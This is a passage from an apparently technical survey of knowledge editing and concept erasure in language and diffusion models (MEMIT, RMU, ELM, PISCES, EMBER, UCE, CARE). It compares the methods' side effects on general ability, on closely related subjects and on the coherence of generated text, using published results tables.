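When Liu and colleagues ran the version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, the weight norm also jumped at around 6,000 edits, just as sentiment classification accuracy and edit success fell sharply. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) had already linked the loss of general abilities under ROME to noise that moves the edited matrix away from its original values.

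But a larger norm isn't harmful in itself. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-2-7B after further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python and after two kinds of fine-tuning on programming questions. The norms of the weight matrices rose every time, without hurting performance. They suspect the growth was harmless because all the matrices grew together, whereas editing enlarges only a few.

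The same study measured activations in GPT2-XL after 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17. The norm of the edited matrix had grown, but activations in later layers had shrunk, to about half their original norm by layer 40. The activations had also shifted enough that linear classifiers, which could tell the original model's layers apart almost perfectly, began to assign the edited model's activations to the wrong layers. The later layers were therefore receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

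The norm can also fail to reflect any damage at all, because a random rotation can damage a model without changing the norm or the coding rate. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits weights by multiplying them by orthogonal matrices, which preserves the norm exactly, and reports that Llama-3-8B kept its general abilities. The paper also attributes this to small deviations from the original model, so the constant norm cannot be the only reason the edits work.

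*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) proposes an indicator that depends on direction. The directions that a weight matrix stretches most form its dominant singular subspace, where general abilities appear to be concentrated. Over 20 rounds of editing, scores stayed stable at first and collapsed after round 10, while the similarity between the edited and original subspaces declined markedly.

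Part of the norm's growth may be a symptom of collapse. Liu and colleagues note that their bounds assume keys and corrections of limited size, which fails near collapse because both can grow with the weights. A failing model then needs larger corrections, which enlarge the weights further. A sudden jump in the norm is therefore a good warning sign for one editor working on one model, but a poor way to compare different methods. In the table above, the norm of layer 4 rose by 25% with almost no loss on MMLU.

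Trimming each update afterwards helps less than changing how updates combine. When Liu and colleagues applied four trimming methods to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, the model collapsed only a few hundred edits later than it did without them.

### Erasing a whole subject with RMU and ELM

Removing everything a model knows about a subject is harder than replacing one fact. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes the early layers so that text about the subject produces scaled random vectors, while neutral text still produces its usual activations. RMU does not limit how much the activations change on text about the subject.

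Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, target the model's output instead. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the original model to estimate how probable a text would be if a novice had written it and if an expert had. It then lowers the probability of text the expert would be more likely to write. ELM trains small low-rank additions to the weights to reproduce these altered predictions. A second training objective preserves predictions on unrelated text, and a third trains the model to write fluently when someone asks about the erased subject.

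The table gives their results for the 2023 model Zephyr-7B. Random guessing would score 25% on the first two rows. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10.

| Measure | Original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased biosecurity questions (%) | 64.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| Erased cybersecurity questions (%) | 44.3 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Reverse perplexity | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |

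Reverse perplexity is the perplexity of the edited model's text about the erased subject, computed with a different, unedited language model. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a high value means that the second model assigns the text a low probability. RMU does slightly less damage than ELM as measured by MMLU and MT-Bench, but its reverse perplexity is four times the original model's, and Gandikota and colleagues describe its text on the erased subject as obvious gibberish.

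A rise in perplexity is a useful warning, but a low value does not show that an edited model is undamaged. Dull or repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model that writes worse after editing can score better than the original. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, ELM lowered reverse perplexity from 9.1 to 4.5, but MT-Bench fell from 5.6 to 4.8 and MMLU from 62.1% to 57.2%.

Gandikota and colleagues also compared the norms (lengths) of ELM's and RMU's activations on text about the erased subject. Both methods produced abnormal norms in the early layers. With ELM the norms returned to normal in the middle layers, but with RMU they stayed abnormal through the last layer. The researchers suspect that this late disruption damages RMU's fluency. This is one of the clearer cases for measuring norms, but it depends on checking every layer, since the two methods look alike in the early ones. The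 comparison covers only text about the erased subject, where RMU scrambles activations on purpose.

### PISCES and the cost to similar subjects

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit narrower parts of the weights. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its second matrix. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to split each of these vectors into features, and selects the features whose associated words belong to the concept. In the vectors where those features are strong, it sets them to negative values and rebuilds the vector. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because each reconstruction adds a small error and the errors accumulate.

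Eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, were erased from two models, and 100 settings were tried for each method. Similar-domain questions test related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target is Harry Potter. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score. Lower is better in the "Concept" columns, and higher is better elsewhere.

| Method | Concept, Gemma-2-2B | Similar, Gemma | MMLU, Gemma | Coherence, Gemma | Concept, Llama-3.1-8B | Similar, Llama | MMLU, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
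|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

With all five methods, scores on similar subjects fell more than MMLU scores did. In the most striking result, Llama edited with ELM kept 98% of its MMLU score and of its coherence but lost 29% of its score on similar subjects. The general tests alone would have made this edit look almost harmless.

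AlphaEdit erased concepts poorly and also damaged other knowledge. In Llama, nearly three quarters of the concept accuracy remained, and the MMLU score fell by a fifth despite the null space that was supposed to protect other knowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that fact editors are poorly suited to concept erasure, since erasing uranium means listing and editing every relation the model encodes about it.

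PISCES was the most precise of the five methods, though its lead over RMU in Llama is within the margin of error. It clearly had the least leakage. After the researchers further trained Llama on text about the concept with the answers removed, the model recovered 65% of its original accuracy with PISCES and 93% or more with each of the other methods.

In PISCES, the amount of editing did predict general damage. Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, the number of selected features correlated at −0.64 with MMLU performance, which the researchers attribute to accumulated reconstruction errors. Comparing edits by size is fair here because they were all of the same kind and in the same model. However, 11 concepts is a small sample, and concepts that need more features may also overlap more with other knowledge.

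### Why the exam average hides the loss

In that table, MMLU is multiple choice, while the similar-domain questions require free-form answers. The unedited Gemma model scores about 54% on MMLU, so a model that guessed every answer would still keep 46% of that score. MEMIT and AlphaEdit kept 57%, barely above guessing.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, asked their similar-domain questions in both formats, which allows a fairer comparison. They added a new step, EMBER, to existing erasers. Most weight erasers change only the MLP blocks, but a model also stores knowledge in its token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. EMBER breaks these vectors into shared features, picks out the ones that belong to the concept, and subtracts them from the embeddings of the few tokens that contain them.

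The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over 18 concepts. CRISP, another eraser, fine-tunes the model to suppress autoencoder features that respond to the concept. Coherence is the average of two scores, each with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Concept, multiple choice (%) | Similar, multiple choice (%) | Concept, free answer (%) | Similar, free answer (%) | MMLU (%) | Coherence |
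|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 92.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 | 65.0 | 1.96 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 4.2 | 44.9 | 62.2 | 1.95 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 8.1 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 1.90 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 4.8 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 1.92 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 10.8 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 1.91 |
| EMBER alone | 45.8 | 85.4 | 35.8 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 1.91 |

With RMU, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 14 points on similar subjects but by only 3 on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, so format alone does not explain the gap. Format still has a large effect, since the loss on similar subjects was 34 points when the model had to produce the answers itself. An edited model may still select a correct answer that it can no longer produce. Coherence hardly changed in any row, so fluent text does not show that the neighbouring knowledge survived.

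An average over 57 subjects dilutes this sort of loss. If an edit lowered scores by 20 points in three subjects and left the other 54 unchanged, the average would fall by about one point, as it did for Zephyr with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues examined the individual MMLU subjects closest to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and found that both RMU and ELM lowered scores there.

Adding EMBER recovered 12 to 13 points of free-answer accuracy on similar subjects. Some of this may reflect weaker erasure, since accuracy on the concept itself also rose, from 4% to 8% with RMU. In the multiple-choice format, for which the researchers tuned the methods, both scores improved. EMBER also made the concept harder to relearn. After further training on it, accuracy returned to 47% with RMU and EMBER, compared with 70% with RMU alone.

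In the same study, Suslik and colleagues used a control to separate the effect of an edit's size from that of its direction. They added random noise to the same token embeddings, scaled to the size of EMBER's change to each token, and tuned its overall strength separately. In Llama, accuracy on the concept was 76.9% with the noise, compared with 45.8% with EMBER. The noise also did less harm to similar subjects, where accuracy was 90.6%. The direction of EMBER's edit caused most of the erasure and, it seems, most of the side effects.

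The study also traced the damage to individual words. EMBER changed at most 0.14% of Llama's vocabulary for any concept. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally, but it described "romance" as a musical genre and got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The more exclusively a word belonged to the erased concept, the more likely the answer was to be incoherent. Erasure methods that don't change the embeddings showed the same pattern.

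### Neighbouring concepts in image generators

Erasers for image generators have a similar problem. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasers on Stable Diffusion with 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red metallic chair". The researchers generated four images for each prompt and used recognition models to check whether the requested object appeared.

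According to one of these checkers, CLIP, the erased concepts and their variants still appeared in 23% to 34% of images, down from 93%. Concepts that the model should have kept appeared in 53% to 67%, down from 92%, and the loss was worst for those most similar to the erased concept. After the researchers erased "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair either, whichever method they used. Attributes also moved to the wrong object more often, in 52% to 61% of cases after erasure compared with 35% before. With "couch" erased, for example, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

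One of the six methods, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), minimises the same kind of objective as MEMIT, applied to the matrices through which the prompt steers the image. It preserved 67%, more than the other five. *Double Projections* tested UCE with different controls, nine other objects including a church, a golf ball and a tench (a fish), and found an average loss of only 6.7 points. The two studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that few of the nine objects resemble each other, while the larger benchmark contains many close variants.

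*Double Projections* adds two steps to UCE. The first replaces the erased concept with its projection onto a set of safe concepts, which usually needs a smaller change to the weights than an arbitrary substitute would. The second confines the change to the null space of the preserved concepts, as AlphaEdit does. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut the loss on other objects to 2.4 points and lowered the erased object's recognition rate to 0.8%, from 7.8% with UCE. In FLUX, a newer image model, the loss fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

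An exact null space is easier to find here because a short list of preserved concepts leaves most directions unused. Preservation was still imperfect in Stable Diffusion. The model adds a vector for each word's position in the prompt, so the matrices never receive the bare concept vector that the guarantee covers. In FLUX, the researchers avoided this problem by editing the embedding layer, before the position is added.

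Upman, Jain and Gowda approach the overlap differently in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026). Their method, CARE, edits activations while the model draws and leaves the weights alone. An older method, AdaVD, deletes the direction t that represents the target. But the direction for Snoopy also contains features that cartoon characters share, so deleting it harms Mickey Mouse. CARE records vectors for a few concepts to keep, as the rows of a table B, and deletes the direction

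d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

instead, where M is the number of kept concepts. The inverse plays down the parts of t that the kept concepts have in common, and γ sets how strongly.

The researchers erased Snoopy, then used the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) to compare images of other subjects with the original model's. Figures for the older methods come from AdaVD's own evaluation.

| Eraser | Mickey Mouse | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
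|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE, which fine-tunes the weights | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| AdaVD | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

MACE changed the other cartoon characters more than it changed other subjects. This pattern was weaker with AdaVD and CARE, which changed legislators about as much as Mickey. CARE erased Snoopy slightly better than AdaVD. When erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE protected the other subjects better than AdaVD but removed less of Mickey.

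The results were sensitive to the choice of concepts to keep. When Upman and colleagues erased the actor Bruce Lee and filled the list with closely related people, erasure was weaker and images of Tom Cruise, their test case, changed more than when the list held unrelated but carefully separated faces. They explain that a list of related people covers part of what makes the target recognisable, so the method protects what it should delete. Setting γ too low also weakened erasure. At 0.1 the model still drew Bruce Lee almost as well as before, while at 0.2 the erasure worked.
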